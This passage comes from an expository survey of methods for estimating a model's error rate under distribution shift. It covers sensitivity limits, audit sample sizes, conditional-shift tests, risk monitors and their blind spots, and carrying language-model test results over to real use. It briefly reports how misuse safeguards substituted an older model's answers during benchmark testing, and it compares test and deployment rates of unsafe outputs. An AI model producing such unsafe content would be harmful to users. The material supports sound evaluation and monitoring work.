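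Calculating a separate range for each model and subtracting one from the other gives a needlessly wide range for the difference, because it can pair one model's score under high survival with the other's under low survival, although both models are scored on the same patients. Suppose the existing model predicts 70% survival for some patients, the candidate predicts 80%, and 80% of such patients survived in the source. With γ = 0.2, between 76.6% and 83.0% of them survive in the target.

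| | 76.6% survive | 83.0% survive |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model's Brier score | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Candidate's Brier score | 0.180 | 0.142 |
| Difference | −0.003 | −0.016 |

The candidate is better in both columns, and the direct range for the difference is −0.016 to −0.003. Subtracting the separate ranges gives −0.042 to 0.022, which is about five times as wide and includes zero, so it doesn't settle which model is better. Even if two models are identical, and the true difference is therefore exactly zero, subtraction can still give a range. Choi and colleagues prove that the direct range is never wider than the one from subtraction. It is strictly narrower whenever both models' predictions fall on the same side of 50% for some patients whose survival odds may shift.

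They tested both methods in simulations where the existing model was better. The source had 100 to 500 patients, 30% to 70% of whom were censored, meaning that follow-up ended before the researchers saw the patient die. The subtracted ranges were about 2.5 times as wide as the direct ones. With γ = 0.2 and allowance for sampling error, the direct method correctly favoured the existing model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the setting, while subtraction did so in 7% to 20%. The direct method favoured the wrong model in at most 1 run in 1,000.

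However, the intervals allowed too little for sampling error. They were meant to contain the full range in 95% of runs. With the direct method, they did so in 88% to 94% of runs when 30% or 50% of patients were censored, and in 81% to 86% when 70% were. The simulations never included a shift larger than γ, the analyst's limit, so the low rate of wrong choices applies only when the actual shift is within that limit.

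Three tests on real data gave fewer decisions. The researchers moved models from breast cancer patients in Rotterdam to patients in Germany, from earlier to later Rotterdam patients, and between two studies of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the source data. With γ = 0.2, the direct method favoured the candidate in 30, 11 and 8 of the splits respectively, and subtraction did so in 1, 0 and 0. In the Wilms tumour test, the subtracted ranges were typically 13 times as wide as the direct ones, because both models' predictions fell on the same side of 50% for nearly every patient. Even the direct method left most comparisons in that test undecided.

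Whenever the method chose a model, its choice agreed with later outcomes. But the candidate always did better on those outcomes, so these tests don't show how the method performs when the existing model is better. In one Wilms tumour analysis, the difference estimated from later outcomes lay outside the direct range even at γ = 0.5. The shift may have been larger than γ = 0.5 allows, or the estimates may have been inaccurate.

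Choi and colleagues reduce each patient to two predictions, and covariate shift may not hold for those predictions even if it holds for the full record. The limit γ therefore has to cover this possible failure as well as any change in how outcomes depend on the full record.

### Worst cases and plausible shifts

Another approach estimates how bad the error rate could get. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), Subbaswamy and colleagues have the user choose a proportion of the population and divide the variables into "immutable" ones, whose distribution stays fixed, and "mutable" ones, whose distribution may change. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss. A low loss in that subpopulation is evidence that the model can withstand this type of shift, while a high loss can guide further development or be used to warn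 users.

In the running example, age would be immutable and illness at a given age mutable. If the proportion is a half, the worst half of each age group contains all of its ill patients, so the error rate doubles to 10% for younger patients and 40% for older ones. With the target population's mix of ages, the overall rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%. If the proportion is a fifth, every older patient in the subpopulation is ill, and the overall rate is 70%.

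*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) argues that a plausible proportion is hard to choose and that the worst case may be absurd. Its example is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. In the source population, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any proportion below 27%, the worst subpopulation is one in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital works like that, so the worst-case loss does little to help a hospital decide whether to adopt the model.

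Their alternative is to describe the change itself with a few parameters. The log-odds of being tested might change by δ₀ for healthy patients and by δ₀ + δ₁ for sick ones. An analyst who expects a general change in testing policy can set δ₁ to zero and let δ₀ vary between −2 and 2. The share of healthy patients tested then ranges from about 5% to 73%, and the share of sick patients tested from about 27% to 95%. At every value of δ₀, sick patients are more likely to be tested than healthy ones. In the simulated example, a small general increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance, while a large increase or any decrease made it worse.

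With many parameters, finding the worst combination exactly is generally too hard, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters. The analyst can estimate its coefficients from source data without calculating any weights. The same approximation works for the tilt in the running example, where it can be compared with the exact answer. In percentage points, with the target's ages, it is

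error rate ≈ 14 + 11.5η + 3.7η²

Doubling the odds (η = 0.69) gives 23.8%, the same as the exact calculation to one decimal place. The approximation gets worse as the shift grows.

They tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for how attributes such as baldness and lipstick relate to gender and age. Its accuracy was 91.2%. The worst small shift that the quadratic method found lowered accuracy to 87.4% on average, while a search based on reweighting found shifts that lowered it only to 88.9%. When they allowed shifts four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average. The method also shows which changes make up the damaging shift. In one case, the largest change raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%.

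Parametric sets avoid absurd cases by excluding most possible shifts, but the analyst may exclude the one that occurs. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will then look better than it should. The variables that shift must also be recorded, so the method can't represent a new scanner that makes the same faces look different. The analyst can compromise by reporting a parametric range for the expected changes alongside the wider range that allows separate shifts in each group.

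### Ranges based on earlier populations

An organization that has used a model in several places may know how wrong its past estimates were. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use that record to widen new intervals. They assume that the estimate's bias varies from one population to the next like a draw from a bell curve with mean ρ and variance γ², a different γ from the limit above. From past populations with known outcomes, they take the differences between estimate and truth. The average difference estimates ρ. The variance of the differences, minus the part that sampling error explains, estimates γ². The new 95% interval is

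estimate − ρ ± 1.96 √(s² + γ²)

where s is the new estimate's ordinary standard error.

Suppose five earlier clinics used the model in the running example, and the reweighted estimates differed from the true error rates by −6, −1, +2, −3 and +3 points. These differences have a mean of −1 and a variance of 10.8. If each difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, sampling accounts for 3.2 of the variance, which leaves γ² = 7.6. The new estimate of 14% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its ordinary interval runs from 10.7% to 17.3%. The adjusted interval runs from 8.7% to 21.3%. If the older group's illness rate has risen to 30%, the true error rate is 20%, which only the adjusted interval contains.

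In a test on online comments from 25 publications, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues estimated the share of toxic comments from a classifier's scores, then compared the result with human labels. The ordinary 95% intervals overlapped with those based on the labels for 64% of publications, and the adjusted ones for 96%. The adjusted intervals were also wider, at 1.3 times the width of the label-based ones, compared with half the width for the ordinary intervals. For treatment effects in a set of long-running experiments, the adjustment raised overlap from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is an easier test than containing the true value, so these percentages make both kinds of interval look more reliable than they are.

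This method needs only the past estimates and their standard errors, not the individual records, and it also works on top of reweighting. In simulations with pure covariate shift and correct weights, it barely widened the intervals. Under strong conditional shift, the intervals stopped shrinking as the samples grew, as they should when bias dominates. With only five simulated populations, the estimates of ρ and γ² were unreliable. Resampling the past populations reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The 95% refers to an average over populations like the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a new population that has changed in a way none of them did.

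#### Several sources with one target

Comparing estimates from several earlier populations can also reveal a false assumption. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, give each source study its own exponential tilt and use the target's known outcome rate to set the size of each tilt. Every study then yields an estimate of the same quantity in the target, such as the share of ill patients the model detects. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error allows, at least one assumption is false, though the data don't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the studies may share a fault.

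With few sites, the range may depend almost entirely on assumptions. The same difficulty arises when predicting treatment effects instead of model errors. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses microcredit experiments in six countries to predict the effect on household revenue in a seventh. Its model has nine terms for local conditions such as interest rates and loan sizes. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the terms remain unknown, however many households each experiment included.

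They therefore added restrictions one at a time. For Bosnia, a limit on the size of each term and an assumption about interest rates left a range 4,390 revenue units wide. They then also assumed that no interaction or squared term mattered more than any direct one, which narrowed the range to between 37 and 127. The Bosnian experiment, which they had held out, gave an effect of 80. For Morocco, where the experiment gave 81, the same restrictions left a range from −1,653 to 4,763.

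The success in Bosnia is fragile. With sampling error included, the interval ran from −1,070 to 1,407, and removing any one of the six countries made the range include zero. In four of seven random splits of the data, no set of effects satisfied both the restrictions and the estimates. The narrow range came mainly from the last assumption, and a weaker version of it would have left the sign of the effect unknown.

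#### Outcomes that both populations record

Sometimes the analyst has no final outcomes for the target population but does have earlier ones. Lee, Jeon and Yang (2026), in *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift*, consider two groups of preschool children. Both groups took tests at the end of preschool, but researchers recorded kindergarten mathematics scores only for the earlier group. Lee, Jeon and Yang call such tests "bridge outcomes". If children in the later group score differently on them from children in the earlier group with the same background, the analyst can see part of the conditional shift directly.

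The method assumes that the final outcome has shifted along with the bridge, then allows for an additional shift that the bridge doesn't reflect. A sensitivity parameter κ measures this remainder, and the analyst sets a limit K on its size. When scores follow bell curves, the formulas are simple:

- centre of the range = estimate under covariate shift + shift in the bridge × σ_Y/σ_Z
- width of the range = 2K σ_Y (1 − R²)

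Here σ_Y and σ_Z are the standard deviations of the final outcome and the bridge among children with the same background, and R² is the share of the remaining variation in the final outcome that the bridge explains. If σ_Y is 15 points, σ_Z is 10, and preschool scores have fallen by 4 points for comparable children, the centre of the range moves down by 6 points. If K = 0.3 and R² = 0.5 as well, the range is 4.5 points wide. A bridge with R² = 0.75 would halve that width, but a larger sample would not reduce it.

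In simulations where the outcome shifted exactly as the bridge suggested, the bridge-based estimate was off by 0.03 on average, while an estimate that assumed covariate shift was off by 3.75. When the remainder equaled the limit, the 95% interval contained the true value in 83% of runs. That share fell to 57% when the remainder was one and a half times the limit and to 34% when it was twice the limit.

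With several bridges, the analyst can check whether they imply the same shift, but can't conclude from their agreement that the final outcome shifted too. Choosing a bridge after seeing the results would also let the analyst influence the answer. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing in advance the bridge closest in meaning to the outcome. If a clinic needs the model's error rate for illness within a year of being cleared, for example, a possible bridge is the model's error on illness within a month.

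### Justifying the limit

The target's inputs fit every value of η equally well, so a limit needs other support, such as a specific mechanism. In the earlier example of an unrecorded treatment, the clinician's limit of 10 points on the difference in treated shares keeps the older group's error rate between 17% and 23%, which corresponds to an odds multiplier between 0.82 and 1.19. The upper end is well below the 1.45 that would change the decision if only the older group shifts.

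Knowing how cases entered the source data can also help limit η. By Bayes' rule, among patients with the same inputs, the odds of being in the target rather than the source are e^η times as high for an ill patient as for a healthy one. In the earlier example, doctors checked 90% of ill older patients and 40% of healthy ones, so moving from the checked patients to all older patients multiplies the odds of illness by 40/90, or about 0.44. An analyst who knows only that doctors check ill patients at least as often as healthy ones, and at most twice as often, can set the multiplier e^η between 0.5 and 1.

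If outcomes from past transfers are available, the analyst can calculate how much the odds changed in each group and base the range on the largest change, or on one large enough to cover most of them. If not, the analyst might use the finding in *Beyond Reweighting* that conditional shift is usually no larger than covariate shift on a standardized scale. In the running example, this bound is too loose to help, because a conditional shift of that size could move the error rate by 26 points, giving a range from 0 to 40%.

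Wherever the limit comes from, the analyst should set it before seeing the range, because it is easy afterward to pick a limit that gives the desired answer. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend this, along with reporting results for the whole set of limits, including the one at which the conclusion changes. Choi and colleagues also ask for clinical or outside evidence to support the limit, and suggest stating it in words that a clinician can dispute, such as "the odds of survival could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 between comparable patients".

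A well-argued limit can still be wrong. The clinician's limit of 10 points would give an error rate between 12.2% and 15.8%, and the clinic would adopt the model. But if the treated share had actually risen from one third to two thirds, the odds of error among older patients would be 1.71 times as high as in the source, and the true error rate would be 20%.

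## Testing the assumption with labelled cases from the new population

The clinic that wrongly trusted its clinician's limit could have discovered the mistake by examining some of its own cleared patients. An audit sample is a set of target cases whose true outcomes somebody deliberately obtains. It can be used to test whether outcomes depend on inputs as they did in the source, and whether the target's error rate matches the reweighted estimate. Someone who only needs the error rate can run just the second test, which requires fewer labels and far weaker assumptions.

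### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the clinic examines n randomly chosen cleared patients and tests whether their error rate is consistent with the estimate of 14%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a correct estimate (the test's level) and wants an 80% chance of rejecting the estimate if the true rate is 20% (the test's power). If p₀ is the estimate and p₁ is the rate to detect, the clinic needs about

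n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For 14% and 20%, this gives about 290 labels.

If the clinic suspects that only the older group has changed, it can examine older patients alone. Distinguishing a 30% error rate from 20% within that group takes about 140 labels, because the gap is 10 points instead of 6. But this design can't detect a change among younger patients. If their error rate had risen from 5% to 20% while the older group's stayed at 20%, the overall rate would again be 20%, but a sample of older patients, however large, would show only the expected 20%.

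A safer design is to set the number of labels for each group in advance and weight the results by each group's share of the target population. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share times the standard deviation of its errors. Here, about 27% of labels would go to younger patients and 73% to older ones. This split lets the clinic check both groups, and about 250 labels are enough if the older group's rate is the one that has risen.

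These numbers hold only if the 14% is exact. An estimate from 1,000 source patients has a standard error of 1.7 points, and allowing for that error raises the required random sample from 290 labels to about 820. A clinic that only wants its own error rate does not need the extra labels, because 290 random labels estimate that rate directly, without weights or source data. If the rate is 20%, the standard error is 2.3 points. The comparison with 14% is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust reweighting at the next clinic, where there may be no labels.

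Testing the whole conditional distribution can take many more labels. In the earlier example of changes that cancel, the younger group's error rate rose from 5% to 8% and the older group's fell from 20% to 18%. Detecting these changes at the same significance level and power would take about 480 labels from younger patients and 3,100 from older ones. The clinic would learn that the covariate shift assumption had failed, but its overall error rate would still be as expected.

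### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Hu and Lei (2020) write in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* that methods based on covariate shift "may be plausible" if their test doesn't reject the assumption. How plausible they are depends on the test's power. With labels for 50 randomly chosen patients, the clinic would have only about a 26% chance of rejecting the 14% estimate if the true rate were 20%. If 8 of the 50 turned out to be ill, the observed rate would be 16%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 29%. That interval includes 14%, but also 20% and 25%.

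The clinic should therefore report the interval, or require evidence that the model is accurate enough. If it will use the model only when the error rate is below 18%, it can start by assuming that the rate is at least 18% and use the model only if a test on the labelled cases rejects that assumption. If the true rate is 14%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 530 labels for 80% power. With a small sample, this test will usually fail to approve the model, whereas the ordinary test will usually fail to reject it.

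### The hardness theorem

With two age groups, the clinic can test covariate shift by comparing illness rates within each group. That doesn't work when inputs are continuous and no value occurs twice. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove a limit on all tests for continuous inputs and outcomes. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every pair of populations in which Y given X is the same, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting a difference, whatever the difference and however large the samples.

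Suppose X is a blood measurement so precise that no two patients share a value, and that at every value 20% of source patients and 30% of target patients are ill, so covariate shift fails. In a second pair of populations, the scale is divided into extremely thin slices, each labelled A or B at random. In both of these populations, the illness rate is 20% at every value in an A slice and 30% at every value in a B slice, so covariate shift holds. But nearly all source patients fall in A slices, and nearly all target patients fall in B slices. If the slices are so thin that no two patients in the data share one, the data look just like those from the first pair. A test that rarely rejects covariate shift for the second pair must therefore rarely reject it for the first, even though the assumption fails there.

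Nobody expects illness rates to alternate like this, and a test can work if the analyst rules it out. Analysts usually do this by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes, the kind of restriction that Ben-David said the covariate shift assumption needs anyway. The theorem doesn't affect an audit of the error rate, because the average error in a random sample has a valid margin of error however irregularly outcomes depend on inputs.

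### Tests that work under further assumptions

Lee and colleagues describe two general ways to build a test. The first pools the two samples and records each case's population in a variable Z. Covariate shift then means that Y and Z are independent given X, so the analyst can use an existing test of conditional independence. Such tests require the number of cases from each population to be random, but here the analyst has fixed it. The paper's algorithm therefore draws the two group sizes at random and discards cases to match those sizes. With 2,000 cases from each population, it keeps 3,785 of the 4,000.

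One test of this type, the generalized covariance measure, predicts both Y and Z from the inputs and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Suppose there are 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, and 60% of the older patients come from the target. If the older group's illness rate is 20% in the source and 30% in the target, the average product of the two errors is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024 among older patients. The average is zero among younger patients, and would be zero in both groups under covariate shift. Because the test averages over all inputs, a rise in one group can cancel out a fall in another.

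The second way is to reweight one sample so that its inputs match the other's, then compare the combinations of input and outcome. For instance, the analyst can train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases using both inputs and outcomes. Under covariate shift, with correct weights, no classifier can be correct more than half the time. In the running example, older ill patients make up 12% of the weighted source and 18% of the target. The best classifier predicts "target" for them and "source" for everyone else, and is correct 53% of the time. A shift that adds 6 points to the error rate is therefore hard to detect with this test.

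Hu and Lei's test also uses weights, but compares ranks. It has three steps:

1. On part of the data, train classifiers to estimate the importance weight w(x) and a score s(x, y), which is the probability of outcome y at input x in the source divided by its probability in the target.
2. On the remaining data, compare every source case with every target case. Whenever the target case has the higher score, add the source case's weight to a total. Break ties at random.
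3. Divide the total by the number of pairs.

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, write the result, apart from ties, as

T = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ w(xᵢ) × 1[s(xᵢ, yᵢ) < s(x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ)]

where i runs over m source cases, j runs over n target cases, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds. The expected value of T is 0.5 under covariate shift and lower under a conditional shift. In the running example, the score is 1 for younger patients, 0.67 for older ill patients and 1.14 for older healthy ones, which gives T = 0.458.

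A poor score only makes this test less likely to detect a shift, but poor weights can cause false alarms. If the test rejects, the analyst can't be sure whether outcomes have changed or the weights are wrong. Chen and Lei add a correction that greatly reduces the effect of small errors in the weights. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, object that Hu and Lei's test needs large samples, partly because it splits the data. Yan and Zhang's own test compares the outcomes of cases with similar inputs and needs no classifier, but its estimate has a non-negligible bias with four or more inputs. It is also slow. Lee and colleagues found that a later version took over five minutes at a sample size of 2,000, while the fastest alternative took less than 0.15 seconds.

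Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, test separately for changes in X, Y, X given Y and Y given X. To make the four comparable, they measure each by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the running example, the divergence is 0.38 for the change in ages and 0.017 for the conditional shift, yet each adds 6 points to the error rate, so the divergence is a poor guide to how much a shift raises the error rate. To test for a change in Y given X, the method simulates outcomes from a fitted model, and it controls false alarms only to the extent that the model is accurate.

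The result can depend heavily on the choice of test. Lee and colleagues applied four conditional independence tests to the same simulated shift. The tests detected it in 7% to 46% of runs with 200 cases in total, and in 29% to 94% with 2,000. The generalized covariance measure was the weakest. In another scenario, it rejected the assumption in at most 5% of runs, no more often than expected by chance, while the strongest test rejected it in up to 97%. But with small samples, the strongest test also gave false alarms in 11% to 17% of runs instead of the intended 5%. Someone who ran all four tests could therefore report only the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

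### Finding where the model fails

Audit labels can also show which cases the model gets wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a labelled target sample to train an "audit model", which predicts whether the old model classifies a case correctly. They use the rest to calibrate sets of plausible labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, averaged over the target population. The method assumes nothing about the type of shift.

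In the running example, an audit model could learn that the old model is correct for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. The clinic would then know which patients to examine again. But if 20% of patients are ill, 290 labelled cases include only about 58 errors, and an even split would leave 29 for training. That is enough to find a broad pattern such as age, but probably not a problem that affects a small group.

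### Adding labels made by another model

True labels are expensive, but a second model can cheaply label every target case. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these model-made labels to make an audit more precise. For an error rate, the estimate is

audit error rate + ω × (predicted error rate in all target cases − predicted error rate in the audit sample)

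A predicted error is a case where the second model disagrees with the model under test. The weight ω controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose 18% of audited patients are ill, and the second model labels 22% of audited patients and 25% of all target patients as ill. The audit sample seems to contain slightly too few ill patients, so with ω = 0.5 the estimate rises to 18% + 0.5 × (25% − 22%) = 19.5%. If the second model overstates the illness rate by the same amount in both groups, the subtraction cancels that bias.

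Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to measures such as the true positive rate. They show that in large samples, with the best ω, the estimate is never less precise than one from the true labels alone. For an error rate, their formula gives

variance = variance from true labels alone × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

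where n is the number of labelled cases, N is the number of unlabelled ones, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual errors. If ρ = 0.7 and there are many unlabelled cases, 290 labels are as informative as about 570. If the second model uses only age, they are as informative as about 320. The model under test can't act as its own second model here, because it never disagrees with itself.

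#### When some groups get more labels than others

The clinic may examine some groups more often than others. Suppose it has 400 younger target patients, 5% of whom are ill, and 600 older ones, 30% of whom are ill. It examines a random 10% of the younger patients and a random 50% of the older ones. The clinic might want any of three error rates, each of which requires different weights for the examined patients.

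| Patients of interest | Weight, younger | Weight, older | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| The 660 not examined | 9 | 1 | 16.4% |
| The 340 examined | 1 | 1 | 27.1% |

Zou and colleagues give a prediction-powered estimator for each of these three targets. They assume that everyone has some chance of being labelled, and that this chance depends only on the recorded inputs. Both assumptions are true by design if the clinic draws the sample itself.

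Labels predicted by a second model don't help an analyst who has true labels only from the source. The analyst could treat source cases as labelled and target cases as unlabelled, but would then have to assume that whether a case is labelled depends only on its inputs, which is the covariate shift assumption again. In the running example, the estimate would approach 14% with any second model, even if the true rate were 20%, because the second model's predictions cancel out.

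### When only some cases get labels

A random audit can become selective if some patients don't attend. Suppose the clinic invites 290 patients, 200 come, and 40 of those (20%) are ill. The rate among all 290 could be anywhere from 13.8%, if the 90 absent patients are all healthy, to 44.8%, if they are all ill.

Weighting by age narrows this range to a single figure, but only by assuming that ill and healthy patients of the same age are equally likely to attend. Zou and colleagues make the same kind of assumption when they estimate each case's unknown chance of being labelled from its inputs. They give the example that people in high-income areas may attend more medical appointments. Recording income could correct for that, but not for patients who attend because they feel ill.

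The clinic could instead choose 30 of the 90 absent patients at random and follow up with them until it has examined all 30. If 3 are ill, it can estimate that 10% of the 90 are ill, which gives an overall rate of (40 + 9)/290 = 16.9%. The extra visits cost more per label, but the clinic no longer has to guess how illness affects attendance.

### Watching the error rate over time

An audit describes the period in which the clinic drew the sample. If nothing changes but the clinic repeats a 5% test on new patients every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential risk monitoring avoids this by using error bounds that hold simultaneously at all times.

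Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such bounds with labels made by a second model. At each step, their monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this exceeds an upper bound on the source population's error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the labelled cases at each step are a random sample, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a preset limit, whatever the shift and however bad the second model. The limit was 25% by default in their experiments, much looser than the usual 5%.

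In the test, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The table gives the approximate step at which each event occurred.

| Task | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with model-made labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

With model-made labels, the alarm came 30 to 40 steps earlier, but still 160 to 220 steps after the limit was passed. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm in the image test. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest.

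Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since the start. Suppose a clinic's error rate is 14% for a year and then jumps to 20%. Even if every outcome were known, the average since the start wouldn't pass 18% until two years after the jump. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, but a clinic that needs a fast response should monitor a shorter period. A clinic that wants to check its reweighted estimate should compare the new error rate with 14% instead of the source's 8%, because otherwise the change in ages alone could trigger the alarm.

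### Blind spots in conformal monitors

A conformal test martingale monitors new cases by scoring how typical each one is and ranking it among the earlier cases. If the cases keep coming from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. The martingale tracks the winnings from bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and large winnings are evidence that the distribution has changed. The score can depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, so unlike a label-free alarm, the martingale can detect a pure conditional shift, though it can detect only changes that affect the scores.

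*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an enormous change that such a monitor misses. X and Y are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. The score is the probability density of Y given X in the original population. When the averages of X and Y both moved from 0 to 2, the winnings grew by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁵. When the averages moved to 20 for X and 10 for Y, the monitor raised no alarm. Y is still centred on half of X after this second change, so it is a pure covariate shift, and predictions of Y from X remain as accurate as before. The lack of an alarm is therefore the right result for someone who wants to detect conditional shift.

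Other blind spots are more harmful. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves that if cases are independent and the score is a fixed function, no monitor of this kind can detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In the bell-curve example, the score depends on Y's distance from its expected value, not the direction. If Y used to be above its expected value half the time and was now always above it, at the same distances, the monitor would miss this conditional shift. In a test on images, where the score was a digit classifier's confidence, the monitor raised no alarm when letters with matching scores replaced the digits, although it quickly detected ordinary letters.

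An analyst concerned about the error rate can use the model's loss as the score. Any change the monitor can't detect then leaves the distribution of losses, and so the error rate, the same. The monitor would still miss changes that cancel out between age groups, so a clinic that also wants to protect each group should monitor the groups separately.

### When labels arrive late

Some outcomes take a long time to become known, and errors are often confirmed before correct predictions. Suppose an error is a cleared patient who becomes ill within a year. The clinic learns about an illness when it appears, but must wait the full year to confirm that a patient stayed healthy. After six months, the error rate among confirmed cases is therefore 100%. If the full-year rate is 20% and half of the illnesses have appeared by then, counting everyone else as healthy gives an estimate of 10%.

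The simplest solution is to follow a fixed group of patients for the full year, but then the result describes a population from a year earlier. For an earlier answer, the clinic can compare illness after six months with the source's six-month rate, reweighted for age. If half of the illnesses appear by then in both populations, the clinic has to distinguish 10% from 7%, which takes about 630 patients instead of 290. This comparison also assumes that illness is detected equally fast in both places. If the target clinic diagnoses patients sooner, its error rate may look too high after six months even if it matches the estimate after a year.

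## Carrying a language model's test results over to real use

A developer tests a language model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave or give wrong answers in use. The test prompts are the source population, and real users' prompts are the target. Part of the covariate shift assumption follows from how the software works, whereas a clinic has to defend the whole assumption from what it knows about its patients.

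Let X be the model's complete input: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents that a search returned and the results of any tools. The model's weights and settings fix the probability π(a|x) of each possible output a. The conditional risk is

R(x) = Σ π(a|x) L(x, a), summed over outputs a

where L(x, a) is the expected loss of output a on input x under some standard of a correct answer. The same weights and settings give the same π in testing and in use. If the standard L is also the same, then R_P(x) = R_Q(x) for every complete input, and only a different mix of inputs can change the error rate.

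A model's error rate in real use can still differ from its error rate on the test for several reasons. The right answer to the same prompt can change, as the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can after an election. The test may give credit for matching an answer key when users need code that works with the rest of their program. The analyst's record may also leave out part of the input, such as the web pages that a search returned for a user's question. If the search now returns worse pages, the model can make more errors on the same recorded question.

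The model can change too. Developers often replace one version with another, and the weights alone don't determine what users get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how such safeguards affected tests of an earlier version. When the safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the API, testers got a refusal, or an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 if they had turned on that option. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such substitutions on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Its score therefore reflects a combination of two models, and customers who leave the option off will get refusals instead of Opus's answers.

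### The same category can hold different prompts

Long prompts rarely repeat, so analysts usually group them by topic or difficulty before reweighting. The covariate shift assumption can then fail for the groups even when it holds for the full prompts, as it can for any coarser version of the inputs.

Suppose a company's model answers billing and technical questions. As in the running example, 80% of the test questions are about billing, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are technical, with a 20% error rate. In use, 60% of questions are technical, so reweighting by topic gives an error rate of 14%. But the model does much better on technical questions when the customer attaches a log file. The employees who wrote the test nearly always attached one, while only half of customers do.

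| | Share of test | Share of use | Importance weight | Error rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Technical, with log file | 18% | 30% | 1.7 | 15% |
| Technical, without log file | 2% | 30% | 15 | 65% |

The true error rate in use is 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.3 × 65% = 26%. The rate for technical questions as a group doubles from 20% to 40%, although the model responds to any given prompt exactly as it did in the test. Reweighting on all three groups would give the right answer, but only 20 of 1,000 test questions would get the largest weight, and the standard error would be about 3.3 points.

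OpenAI's figures suggest that this happens in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often four models produced harmful content in ChatGPT and on "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These are the results for one category, help with violent wrongdoing.

| Model | Unsafe answers on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in use |
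|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

With each of the three new models, the rate on the test and the rate in use moved in opposite directions in at least one of the nine categories. This happened in 8 of 27 comparisons. Chance may explain some of these, since in five of the eight the rate in use changed by less than a factor of 1.5. But prompts that defeated earlier models are not a random sample of their category, so there is no reason to expect a new model's score on them to follow its rate in use.

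### How much real prompts shift

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such changes in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the English prompts by date, place and type of user (how early people joined and how much they used the service). They then made 192 dataset splits, each with training prompts from one group and evaluation prompts from another.

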